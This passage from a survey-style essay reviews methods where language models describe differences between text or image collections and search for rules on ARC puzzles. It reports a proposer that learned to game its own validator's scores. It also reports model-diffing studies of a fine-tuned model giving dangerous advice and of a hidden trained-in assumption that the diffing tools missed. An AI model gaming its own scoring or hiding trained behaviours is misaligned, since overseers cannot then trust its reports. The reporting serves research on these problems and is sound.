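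Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers, to measure the effect of the goal. In one problem, corpus A might be in English and mostly about sport, while corpus B is in French and mostly about art. The stated goal is to find the difference in topic, so "is in English" is the wrong answer even though it separates the corpora perfectly.

| GPT-4 as proposer | Exact answers on SynD5 |
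|---|---|
| Goal and validator | 27% |
| Validator only | 15% |
| Goal only | 8% |
| Neither | 5% |

The scores are low partly because an answer had to be equivalent to the reference to count as correct. The full system reached 53% when near misses were included. On a version made from New York Times articles, it reached 55% counting only equivalent answers, compared with 28% without the goal.

Zhong and colleagues also collected OpenD5, a set of 675 realistic problems without known answers, covering text such as reviews, speeches, song lyrics and student essays. Three of the researchers rated 400 candidate hypotheses blind, and judged 79% relevant when the proposer was given the goal and 52% when it wasn't. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average ratings were 1.68 with the goal and 1.20 without it. Crowd workers saw a much smaller benefit, with averages of 1.56 and 1.44. A stated goal partly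 serves as a prior, because it steers the search away from true but useless sentences, but it doesn't show whether a relevant difference is a cause or a coincidence.

A relevant discovery can still be misleading. One discovery was that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. Zhong and colleagues warn that women may mention people of all kinds more often, and that crowd workers who associate women with family may see family in texts that don't mention it.

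### How much one true sentence predicts

The system produced 3,296 discoveries on OpenD5. Checking one with human readers is expensive, so Zhong and colleagues chose 21 that looked relevant and likely to pass, spent about $1,500 on crowd workers, and kept 13. They set the cutoff so that, on average, fewer than one in ten of the discoveries they kept should be false. Because they picked the 21 by hand, we can't use the 13 successes to estimate what share of the other discoveries would hold up.

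The 13 survivors are useful for another purpose, because validity converts directly into predictive accuracy. Draw a text from A or B with equal chance, and guess A with probability T(h, x). The guess is right with probability

½ × (average of T over A) + ½ × (1 − average of T over B) = ½ (1 + V).

Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary "mention lack of legroom" more often than reviews of the parent airline, with a validity of 0.16. Using that sentence to guess which airline a review is about would give 58% accuracy. The highest validity among the 13 discoveries is 0.21, which gives about 60% accuracy, and the average is about 0.115, which gives 56%. A rule that also used how certain the readers were could do somewhat better. For eight of the discoveries, Zhong and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random text from one corpus gets a higher rating than a random text from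 the other. It ranges from 0.53 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

A description of how two collections differ can be true and important but still be a poor classifier. For example, one of the discoveries with a validity of 0.21 is that news headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more often than headlines from 2019. Most headlines in 2020 were about something else, so this predicate can't identify them as being from 2020. A network trained to tell the years apart could combine thousands of small clues instead of relying on a single predicate.

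Averaged over the 13 discoveries, the model's own score, V′, was about 0.29, two and a half times the human score, V. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, so V′ is more useful for ranking candidates than for estimating the size of a difference. Picking the best of many candidates also inflates scores.

The same gap appeared when Zhong and colleagues tried to train a better proposer. They had Flan-T5 write eight hypotheses about two groups of four texts each and score them itself, then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring one. They repeated this across 30,000 small problems. Its average V′ rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the human score V rose from 0.07 to 0.10. The improvement in V is probably real (p = 0.02), but it is only a fifth as large. The proposer seems to have mostly learned to write hypotheses that its own validator scores highly.

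Naive Bayes, an older classifier based on word counts, can also describe how two corpora differ by listing the words that best distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues found that this works well when single words reveal the difference, as "yo" does for rap. It fails when the user wants a difference in topic between an English and a German corpus, because the most distinctive words are "the" and "die". It also has trouble with biblical style, which depends more on sentence structure than on vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues compared the methods only by inspecting the results and gave no accuracy figures for either. In 2023, the language-model method required about $2.40 in calls to the proposer per problem, plus two hours on a high-end graphics processor for the validator, whereas counting words takes very little computation. A 2024 method reduces the guesswork by relaxing predicates into vectors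 that gradients can adjust.

### From texts to pictures

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to images with a system called VisDiff. A captioning model describes 20 images from each set, GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions, and CLIP ranks the proposals. CLIP is a network that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, which are close together when a sentence fits an image.

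The VisDiff benchmark has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga on a mountain versus people meditating on one, VisDiff's top description scored 61%, and the best of its top five scored 80%. GPT-4 graded the descriptions, giving half marks for partial matches.

The results depended heavily on the choice of interpreter. With the same captions and proposer, the top-description score on the hard pairs was 31% when a language model checked each proposal against the captions, 38% when a vision model answered yes or no about each image, and 61% with CLIP. Dunlap and colleagues credit CLIP's graded scores, which preserve distinctions that a yes-or-no answer loses.

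CLIP also needs far less computation. A question-answering interpreter has to process every image again for each candidate, so 30 candidates on two sets of 100 images take 6,000 calls. CLIP encodes the 200 images and the 30 sentences once each, then compares the resulting vectors with simple arithmetic. Encoding texts and candidates separately would also remove most of the 48,000 calls in the text system, if comparing vectors were accurate enough for properties like "is sarcastic".

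Real collections are rarely as clean as benchmarks, so Dunlap and colleagues swapped some images between the sets. When 30% of the images were in the wrong set, the top description on the hard pairs still scored 49%, compared with 63% in the same experiment without swapping.

Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it. Networks trained on ImageNet lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and there was no settled explanation for the drop. VisDiff's top description of the ImageNetV2 photos was "photos taken from Instagram". Some of them date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, while all of the ImageNet photos are older. Dunlap and colleagues rightly present this as a conjecture about the drop in accuracy, since a difference between two datasets isn't necessarily what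 causes a network's errors.

In another case, VisDiff reported that the images two ImageNet networks misclassified tend to show people interacting with objects. A separate person detector then picked out images with people, and the networks were about three percentage points less accurate on those. As with the spam filter, the description led to a test that could have contradicted it.

Later, *ImageSet2Text* (2025) built a structured description of each whole image set and gave these descriptions to VisDiff's proposer in place of a few captions, which produced better difference descriptions in five of six comparisons. *CCDiff*, by Bisht, Li and colleagues, uses no language model during the search. It takes candidate concepts from an existing vocabulary or a small captioning model, then uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the directions in which the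 two sets have least in common. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of the language-model methods, with no tokens used and more than twice the speed. However, the search can find a difference only if the concept for it is already on the list of candidates.

### Comparing the outputs of two models

Much of the recent work compares texts written by two language models, often the same model before and after some change. These studies also come closer to testing prediction, because they use the hypotheses to guess which model wrote new outputs.

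*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) combines several descriptions. A proposer suggests scales such as "formal to friendly", two other language models place each pair of answers on every scale, and a simple linear classifier weighs the results. The proposer then uses the answers the classifier got wrong to look for missing scales. On real conversations, the method used ten scales to identify which model had written which answer with 80% accuracy and to predict which answer the user preferred with 61%. Results stopped improving after three to five rounds. In a comparison of GPT-3.5's answers with human ones, the method found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had noticed, but missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, itself a GPT model, tends to overlook this fault.

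Statistical checks have become stricter. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by subject, write one hypothesis per group from 20 pairs of answers, and test it on answers to other prompts in the group. They don't tell the judging model which model wrote each answer, and they correct for the number of tests to limit false positives.

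In the first test, one copy of a model was secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, so the difference between the two copies was known in advance. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the right persona. The hypotheses that missed it still separated the two copies with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the correct ones, because they described something related to the persona. A hypothesis can therefore separate two collections well on fresh data without correctly describing what changed.

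Real changes were harder to identify. For a Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on one set of prompts, with an average AUC of 0.74. For a model in which researchers had edited particular facts, 41 of 135 passed, with an average AUC of 0.63.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, split the score into two parts. Frequency is how often the described behaviour appears in a pair of answers, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis then identifies the right model. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, which made it harmful more generally. The hypothesis that it gives unethical or dangerous advice had 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency. Someone who used this hypothesis to identify the model, and guessed at random when the behaviour didn't appear, would be right only 51.7% of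 the time. For a different model, a hypothesis about factual errors had 72% accuracy and 26.5% frequency, so the same method would be right about 56% of the time. A search that maximised overall accuracy would rank a hypothesis like the second above one like the first, although most people would much rather hear about the dangerous advice.

Kempf and colleagues compared a pipeline of language-model calls with one based on sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a network's internal activity. The two did about equally well, and the language-model pipeline gave broader descriptions. Both failed to detect that one model had been trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Their descriptions instead mentioned shorter and sloppier answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in words in the answers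 they had collected, and that few of the prompts could have elicited it.

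## Hypothesis search and small trained networks on ARC puzzles

The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, need exact rules, whereas a loosely worded description such as "gives dangerous advice" can still tell people something useful about a model. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid, with every cell correct. Grids can be up to 30 cells on a side, and each cell has one of ten colours.

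In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) discuss a puzzle they call "Color the Boxes". Two light blue rows and two light blue columns divide the input grid into nine boxes. The output grid has the same lines, but some of the boxes are coloured. Comparing the pairs, a person soon notices that the corner boxes are always black and the middle box is always magenta. It takes a little longer to see that the top box is always red, the bottom one blue, the left one yellow and the right one green. To solve the puzzle, you copy the lines from the new input and fill in the boxes.

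That rule can be stated in one sentence, and anyone can check it against the pairs cell by cell. Researchers have tried to solve ARC with rules in English, rules in Python, and small neural networks trained almost entirely on the puzzles.

### From English to Python

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) used a five-step method in which GPT-4 wrote rules in English and then turned them into programs.

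1. GPT-4 reads the pairs as arrays of numbers, along with two other puzzles that people have already described, and writes 64 hypotheses.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 hypotheses into eight.
3. GPT-4 writes eight Python programs for each of the eight hypotheses. Its prompt contains the pairs as well as the hypothesis.
4. The computer runs the programs on the pairs. If a program reproduces every output grid, the computer runs it on the test input and submits the result.
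5. If every program fails, GPT-4 sees the error messages or wrong outputs and rewrites the programs, for up to three rounds. If none of them passes even then, the program that gets the most pairs right supplies the answer.

Hypotheses in English help GPT-4 decide which programs to write, and Python applies the rule. This avoids errors like *regulatinun* in the string-editing experiment, where the interpreter was given the right rule in English but misapplied it.

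Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 puzzles drawn at random from ARC's 400 training puzzles, with one guess per puzzle.

| Method | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17 |
| 64 programs, no English hypotheses | 23 |
| Summarised hypotheses, then programs | 30 |
| Human-selected hypotheses, then programs | 33 |
| Human-written hypotheses, then programs | 45 |
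| Icecuber, a hand-built search program | 43 |

For the human-selected row, a person looked through GPT-4's 64 hypotheses and picked a correct one if there was one. The human-written hypotheses came from an existing collection of people's descriptions of ARC puzzles. Icecuber won the first ARC competition in 2020 by searching through combinations of hand-coded grid operations, and it uses no language model.

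The seven-point gain from adding English may be partly due to repair. Wang and colleagues mention no repair rounds for the programs-only run. Before any repair, the run with summarised hypotheses solved 24 puzzles, one more than the programs-only run, and repair added the other six. Two simpler tests give better evidence for English, because Wang and colleagues describe no repair for either method and the numbers of programs were similar. Writing hypotheses before programs raised accuracy from 61% to 73% on 1D-ARC, which uses single rows of cells, and from 59% to 69% on List Functions, where the rules transform lists of numbers. On a set of string-editing tasks, GPT-4 scored 94.3% with or without hypotheses.

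### Where the puzzles were lost

For 51 of the 100 ARC puzzles, none of GPT-4's 64 hypotheses was correct. For the other 49, a person could find a correct hypothesis among the 64. GPT-4 wrote a correct program from it for 33 of these puzzles and failed on the other 16.

But programming was a bigger obstacle than those 16 failures suggest. Given human-written rules for all 100 puzzles, GPT-4 still failed on 55. The puzzles it couldn't describe were probably also harder to program. Human-written rules were also not always the best ones for GPT-4 to work from. For one puzzle, the human-written rule mentioned a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 took to mean the first three columns. Its own hypothesis described a 3×3 coloured square and led to a correct program.

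A program can be correct even when the English hypothesis is vague or wrong. The solution to one puzzle is to cut out a shape and place two copies side by side. The summarised hypothesis included the instruction to "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", which barely specifies a rule. The program was still correct, presumably because GPT-4 was also given the example pairs. The human-selected hypothesis for this puzzle contradicts itself. It describes a 2×2 shape and a 3×6 output, but two copies of a 2×2 shape would make a 2×4 grid. Its program worked because it measured the shape in the input grid instead of relying on either size.

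In 2023, GPT-4 was much better at proposing rules for these grids than at applying them. When it had to apply a rule itself, without Python, it solved 19% of the puzzles, whether the rule was its own or a human's. Human-written rules led to two extra solved puzzles when GPT-4 applied them and 28 when Python did.

With one exception, programs that passed every example pair also got the test grid right. A puzzle has only two to five examples, but each output grid can have hundreds of cells, and a wrong rule is unlikely to get them all right. Many more wrong rules would fit if each example had only a yes-or-no label, so ARC is an unusually good setting for hypothesis search.

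Testing one hypothesis cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 for a puzzle could have cost $96. Wang and colleagues added the summarising step to reduce this cost, even though it sometimes made correct hypotheses vague or dropped them.

### Berman's return to English

The software developer Jeremy Berman built two systems that search for a rule by evolution, generating candidates and revising the best. He described the first in 2024 in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. It evolved Python functions and scored 53.6% on a hidden set of puzzles kept by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions. ARC Prize calls this set semi-private because it isn't online, but companies see the puzzles when their models are tested.

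The original benchmark now has the name ARC-AGI-1. In 2025, ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, with rules that take more steps of reasoning. Berman found that these rules often led to long and brittle code, so he replaced the Python with English and used Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, as both proposer and interpreter. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, gives the procedure:

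- Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other Grok-4 calls apply each one to the input grids of the pairs, and the score is the share of pairs they get right, with partial credit for correct cells.
- If no instructions solve every pair, Grok-4 revises each of the best five separately. It sees the wrong outputs and a marked-up comparison with the right ones.
- If that fails too, Grok-4 sees the five best instructions together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

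This gives at most 40 instructions per puzzle. Scoring 40 instructions on three pairs takes 120 interpreter calls, each of which may involve a lot of reasoning. By comparison, running 40 Python programs on the same pairs takes almost no compute.

Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists scores of 66.7% and 16.0% for Grok-4 alone, so the system scored about 13 points higher on each benchmark. Berman doesn't report a run in which Grok-4 answers each puzzle many times and the most common answer is chosen, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the written rules. Still, it had become practical to have a language model apply rules written in English, which it wasn't with GPT-4 two years earlier.

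It isn't clear that English was better than code. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reports that another evolutionary system, which searched for programs, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and was less expensive than Berman's. The interpreter also remained unreliable. After collecting more than 100,000 reasoning traces, Berman complained that models would think for 20 minutes and then confidently call an object symmetrical when it obviously wasn't.

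Ordinary reasoning models have since surpassed these results. The Decoder describes ARC-AGI-1 as effectively saturated and reports that ARC-AGI-2 is now approaching saturation too. According to the AI company Imbue (2026), the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro at the start of 2026 to 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think by late February.

These models may be doing something similar to hypothesis search internally, proposing and revising rules within one long answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, suggests that a model's written reasoning can be seen as a program in natural language, and notes that commercial models check and correct themselves on ARC puzzles. But nobody has separated the rule from the rest of the reasoning or scored it on the pairs.

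### A network for each puzzle

Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, trains a new network from random weights on each puzzle and uses no other training data.

Liao and Gu look for the shortest description of the puzzle. Suppose you had to send someone all of its grids using as few bits as possible. You could list every cell, but sending the rule and the few details that differ between pairs would take fewer bits. You could fill in the missing answer grid however you liked, since you wouldn't have to send any corrections for it. Liao and Gu assume that the shortest description will fill it in correctly.

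Searching through all possible programs for the shortest would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a network that turns random numbers z into a complete set of grids. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of z to minimise

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids).

The KL term measures how far the distribution of z, with mean μ and spread Σ, is from random noise. This is roughly the number of bits needed to describe what is special about the puzzle. The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. Christiano's objective for choosing a text has the same two parts, one for how plausible the hypothesis is and one for how well it fits the data. Here, the length of the code replaces a human's judgement of plausibility.

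On "Color the Boxes", the network had learned to copy the light blue lines by step 50. By step 200 it was drawing blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 it had the right colours in the side boxes. It had stopped improving by step 1,500. Liao and Gu then examined z and found that 14 of its 18 parts had dropped to zero information. The other four held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is very close to the rule a person would write down, though reading it took statistical analysis. Liao and Gu call this a lucky run because in some repeats one of the four necessary parts also dropped to zero, and the network then usually failed.

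CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle, largely because of its design. A U-Net, a standard image network, solved 0.75% when Liao and Gu trained it on the same pairs. They built CompressARC so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the output in the same way, and gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the training puzzles to help choose this design, so CompressARC relies on human knowledge of what ARC puzzles are like, even though it needs no example puzzles for training.

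### Small networks trained on many puzzles

Two other small networks train on all the puzzles together.

| | CompressARC | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 76,000 | 27 million | 7 million |
| Training puzzles | Only the one to be solved | 960 | 960 |
| Altered copies | None | 1,000 per puzzle | 1,000 per puzzle |
| Computing | 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070 | 9.3 hours and $148.50 for 100 hidden puzzles | About 3 days on four H100s |
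| Public evaluation puzzles solved | 20% | 40.3% | 44.6% |

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a network with two modules inspired by fast and slow processing in the brain. The fast module updates several times for each update of the slow one, and the network takes its answer from the slow module. It then feeds its internal state back in and repeats the process, up to 16 times.

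The 960 training puzzles are the 400 ARC training puzzles, 160 from the related ConceptARC collection, and the 400 evaluation puzzles that HRM is tested on. Training on the evaluation puzzles isn't cheating, because it uses only their demonstration pairs and not the answers HRM is tested on. The altered copies are made by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids.

HRM takes one input grid and a code for the puzzle, so it doesn't receive the demonstration pairs together with the test input. During training, it learns a list of numbers for each code. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this list as the only link between a puzzle's demonstrations and its test input. The list therefore serves as a hypothesis, as in Andreas and colleagues' multitask network, which stored numbers for each task instead of a sentence. People can't read the list, and HRM needs more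 training before it can attempt a new puzzle.

Wang, Li and colleagues credited the brain-inspired design for HRM's results. To check this, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* changed one part of the system at a time:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, without any tuning.
- Letting the network refine its answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refining during training.
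- Training on only the 400 evaluation puzzles lowered the score from 41% to 31%.
- Using 300 altered copies per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 copies came within four points.

The 31% figure means that most of HRM's success came from fitting the demonstrations of the test puzzles themselves, and less came from what it learned on the other 560. ARC Prize therefore compares HRM to CompressARC and describes gradient descent as writing a program for each puzzle into the weights. ARC Prize guesses that an HRM trained separately on each puzzle would score about the same as CompressARC, but didn't test this.

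ARC Prize also tested HRM on its semi-private puzzles. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.68.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and numerical working notes, updates the notes several times, and then updates the answer. At test time it solves all the altered copies of a puzzle and takes the most common answer. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. A 27-million-parameter network that answered in one pass scored 21.0% and 0%.

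Adding layers to TRM made it less accurate. On difficult Sudokus with 1,000 training puzzles, a four-layer version scored 79.5% and the two-layer version scored 87.4%, with about the same amount of computing. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfits when there is so little data, but has no theory to explain it.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, simplified the design again. Their network keeps a single set of numbers, some of which change quickly and some slowly, and reads its answer only from the slow ones. They report scores 5.4 points above TRM's published result on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 points above it on ARC-AGI-2. They reran TRM with their own training settings on Sudoku but not on ARC, so the new design may not account for all of the improvement on ARC.

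### Writing rules versus answering directly

The networks above differ from hypothesis search in almost everything, including size, training data and pretraining. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept these three the same by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, in two ways on the same problems. One version learned to write a Python program that explains the pairs, which they call induction. The other learned to produce the test output directly, which they call transduction.

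They started with 100 handwritten programs, each of which solves one ARC training puzzle and can generate new input grids for it. Each program came with an English description. A language model mixed and altered these descriptions to invent new puzzles, then wrote the code for them. This gave 100,000 problems for the early experiments. The largest version had 400,000 problems from several sources, built on 160 handwritten programs.

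| Version | Programs | Direct answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 problems, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 problems, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 400,000 problems, full search | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Smaller search | 14.0% | 32.3% | 36.5% |

These scores are for the 400 public evaluation puzzles with two guesses. In the early experiments, the network that wrote programs and the one that answered directly scored similarly, but each mostly solved puzzles that the other didn't. Two networks can easily differ by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each from different random starting points. Copies that used the same approach tended to solve the same puzzles.

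The network that wrote programs did better at counting and at puzzles that combine several ideas, while the network that answered directly did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A person can see this at a glance, but it is awkward to define in code. Li and colleagues found the difference surprising because, with unlimited training data, both networks should in theory learn to give the same answers.

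The approaches are also easy to combine because programs, unlike direct answers, can be checked against the example pairs. The combined system searches for a program that reproduces every pair, and uses the direct answer only if it can't find one. About 9% of the programs that passed this check still got the test grid wrong. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the passing programs were right, so a majority vote would fix the mistake.

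Solving puzzles by writing rules takes a lot of search. In the full version, the network wrote 20,000 programs for each puzzle. When Li and colleagues cut this to a few hundred, its score fell from 38% to 14%. The score for predicting answers directly fell less when computing was also reduced, from 43% to 32%. The 43% relied partly on test-time training, which briefly trains the network on the pairs of the puzzle it is about to solve. This makes the method more similar to CompressARC and HRM.

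*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best hypothesis-search systems and the best trained networks each scored around 40% alone, and that every top entry combined the two approaches.

Training on 400,000 problems may conflict with the purpose of ARC, which is supposed to test learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues reply that the real training data is the 160 handwritten programs and the rest is computation. They call the method sample-efficient but not compute-efficient. However, when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-4o-mini, the program writer's score rose from 11.1% to 18.8% with the same 100 handwritten programs. This counts against part of their argument, because the extra information must have come from GPT-4.

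### Which scores are comparable

ARC scores depend heavily on which puzzles are used. The public evaluation puzzles are harder than the training puzzles, and systems usually score lower still on the semi-private set. HRM scored about 41% on the public evaluation set and 32% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize lists Berman's 2024 system at 58.5% on public puzzles and 53.6% on semi-private ones, and a system combining Li and colleagues' models with work from MIT at 62.8% and 47.5%.

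The fairest comparison between rules and small networks uses the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses. The best program writer from Li and colleagues scored 38.0%, HRM 40.3%, the best direct-answer network 43.0% and TRM 44.6%. With 400 puzzles, chance could account for differences of a few points, but the combined system's 56.8% is clearly higher. TRM has about a thousandth as many parameters as the Llama models and used no pretraining.

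Hypothesis Search doesn't belong in this group because Wang, Zelikman and colleagues tested it on the easier training puzzles. CompressARC's result on those puzzles is a better comparison. CompressARC solved 34.75% of them with two guesses, while Hypothesis Search with GPT-4 solved 30% of a random sample with one. Given the extra guess and the small sample, a network with 76,000 parameters, trained on one puzzle at a time, performed about as well as a search through 64 hypotheses by one of the strongest language models of 2023. However, CompressARC's designers could look at these training puzzles while they built it.

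On the semi-private set used for the leaderboard, Berman's English rules scored much higher than HRM, with 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle against 32% at $1.48. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 29.4% and 2%. Both systems had only a few pairs from which to learn each rule, but Grok-4 could also use what it had learned in pretraining, while HRM started from random weights and trained only on coloured grids.

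## Iterative refinement and Bayesian sampling of rules

When Berman's first 30 sets of instructions failed, his program rewrote the best five and dropped the rest. A search that goes beyond its first guesses can ask for a better version of the rule that fits best so far, or it can keep a population of rules, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. *RLIE* (2025) similarly distinguishes between refining a single hypothesis and maintaining a pool of candidates.

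Suppose a hidden rule turns [3, 8, 5] into [3]. "Keep the first number" and "keep the smallest number" both fit. If the hidden rule is "keep the first number", a search that keeps only "keep the smallest number" as a candidate will fail on [8, 3, 5] and must then revise that rule until it finds the right one. A search that keeps both candidates can drop the wrong one. It can also select [8, 3, 5] as a useful list to query, because the two rules give different outputs for it.

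### Refining the best rule

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested the first approach by running the propose-score-refine loop with GPT-4. In each round, GPT-4 writes one or five rules, and a program outside the model scores them. The feedback on the best rule lists each failed example with the expected output and the output the rule produced. The search runs for at most one or three rounds, and stops early if a rule gets every example right.

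They used four sets of tasks:

- In ACRE, certain objects, called Blickets, switch on a machine. GPT-4 sees six examples and sorts the objects into Blickets, non-Blickets and undetermined ones.
- In MiniSCAN, invented commands stand for sequences of colours, so that "siun mcneilt" might mean blue three times. GPT-4 sees 14 examples and writes a small grammar, which a parser applies.
- In List Functions, a rule turns one list of numbers into another. GPT-4 sees eight examples and writes a rule in English, then translates it into Python.
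- MiniARC has ARC-style puzzles on 5×5 grids, with three examples each. GPT-4 again writes English and translates it.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. A task counts as solved only if every answer on its new inputs is right.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rule | 28 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| One rule, one round | 45 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
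| Five rules, one round | 48 | 70 | 52 | 9 |
| One rule, up to three rounds | 47 | 95 | 53 | 7 |
| Five rules, up to three rounds | 59 | 85 | 61 | 15 |

The full search clearly beat direct answering on the first three datasets. On MiniARC, the search solved 19 of 130 puzzles, while direct answering solved 18 but got more individual grids right (33% against 19%). Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of these puzzles depend on matching visual patterns that a model may be able to continue but not describe.

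Generating more candidate rules per round usually helped, but on MiniSCAN, in searches of up to three rounds, five rules per round did worse than one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the selection step overfits, since a grammar can fit all 14 examples and still be wrong about longer commands. The one-rule runs also used the model's most probable output, while the five-rule runs sampled more randomly, which may explain some of the difference.

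The search was sometimes cheaper than answering directly. On MiniSCAN, finding a grammar took about six calls and cost 4.5 cents, and the parser could then apply that grammar to any number of commands. Ten direct answers cost 7.9 cents. On MiniARC, however, a search cost 36.5 cents, compared with 6.4 cents for direct answers.

All the baselines were other ways of prompting a language model. Qiu and colleagues did not train a network on any of the four sets, so we can't tell from the results whether a small network would have needed more examples.

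The refinements were mostly small. GPT-4 tended to patch a rule with an exception for the example it had failed on. In one case it changed "Remove the value 2 from the input list" to a rule that removes 6 if the list contains a 6 and otherwise removes 2. Patches like this can't correct a first idea that is entirely wrong, and the failed straight-line run in verbalized machine learning got stuck for the same reason.

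Revision can also make a rule worse. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) applied this kind of loop to scientific tasks with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stopped the loop early if performance dropped, to keep weaker models from degrading their own rules.

### Stating a rule and applying it

In the runs above, programs applied the rules. Qiu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 its own rules, without the examples, and asked it to apply them to new inputs. The figures below are the percentages of individual outputs that were correct.

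| Interpreter | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 82.5 | 93.3 | 71.2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 10.8 |

Per-output accuracy on MiniSCAN fell from 93% to 68%, a large drop. The share of tasks with all ten outputs right fell from 85% to zero, but this is a less fair measure, because a model that gets each output right 68% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only about 2% of the time. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a majority vote closed the gap. When GPT-4 also replaced the program during the search and judged its own rules, it solved 32% of the ACRE tasks instead of 59%.

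Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models are excellent at proposing rules but fail to understand the rules they propose. The second claim may be too strong. On List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 itself translated the English rules into Python programs. It therefore understood many of the rules well enough to code them, but made mistakes when it had to carry out the steps itself.

The difficulty of the steps needed to apply a rule seems to matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested language models on 40 linear functions, such as f(x) = 20x − 13, with five examples for each question. GPT-4-turbo gave the right output 30% of the time from the examples alone and 96% of the time when it also had the true function. Applying this kind of rule takes one multiplication and one addition, while applying a MiniSCAN grammar can require several nested substitutions.

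Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.001) between GPT-3.5-turbo's success at finding a function and its success at predicting the output directly from the examples. The model apparently had two fairly separate ways of using the same five examples.

Real languages were harder. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. From sample Kalamang sentences, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo correctly inferred only four or five of 18 grammatical features, and in most cases their rules and word lists didn't improve translation. Most models also made poor use of a correct word list and grammar sketch, so they had trouble applying rules as well as inferring them.

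Newer models appear to apply their rules more consistently, though the evidence is indirect. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked models for both a written rule and an output grid for ConceptARC puzzles. The grid almost always followed the rule, even when the grid was wrong. But the models gave both in the same answer, so they could have fitted one to the other, whereas GPT-4 had to apply a finished rule to new inputs.

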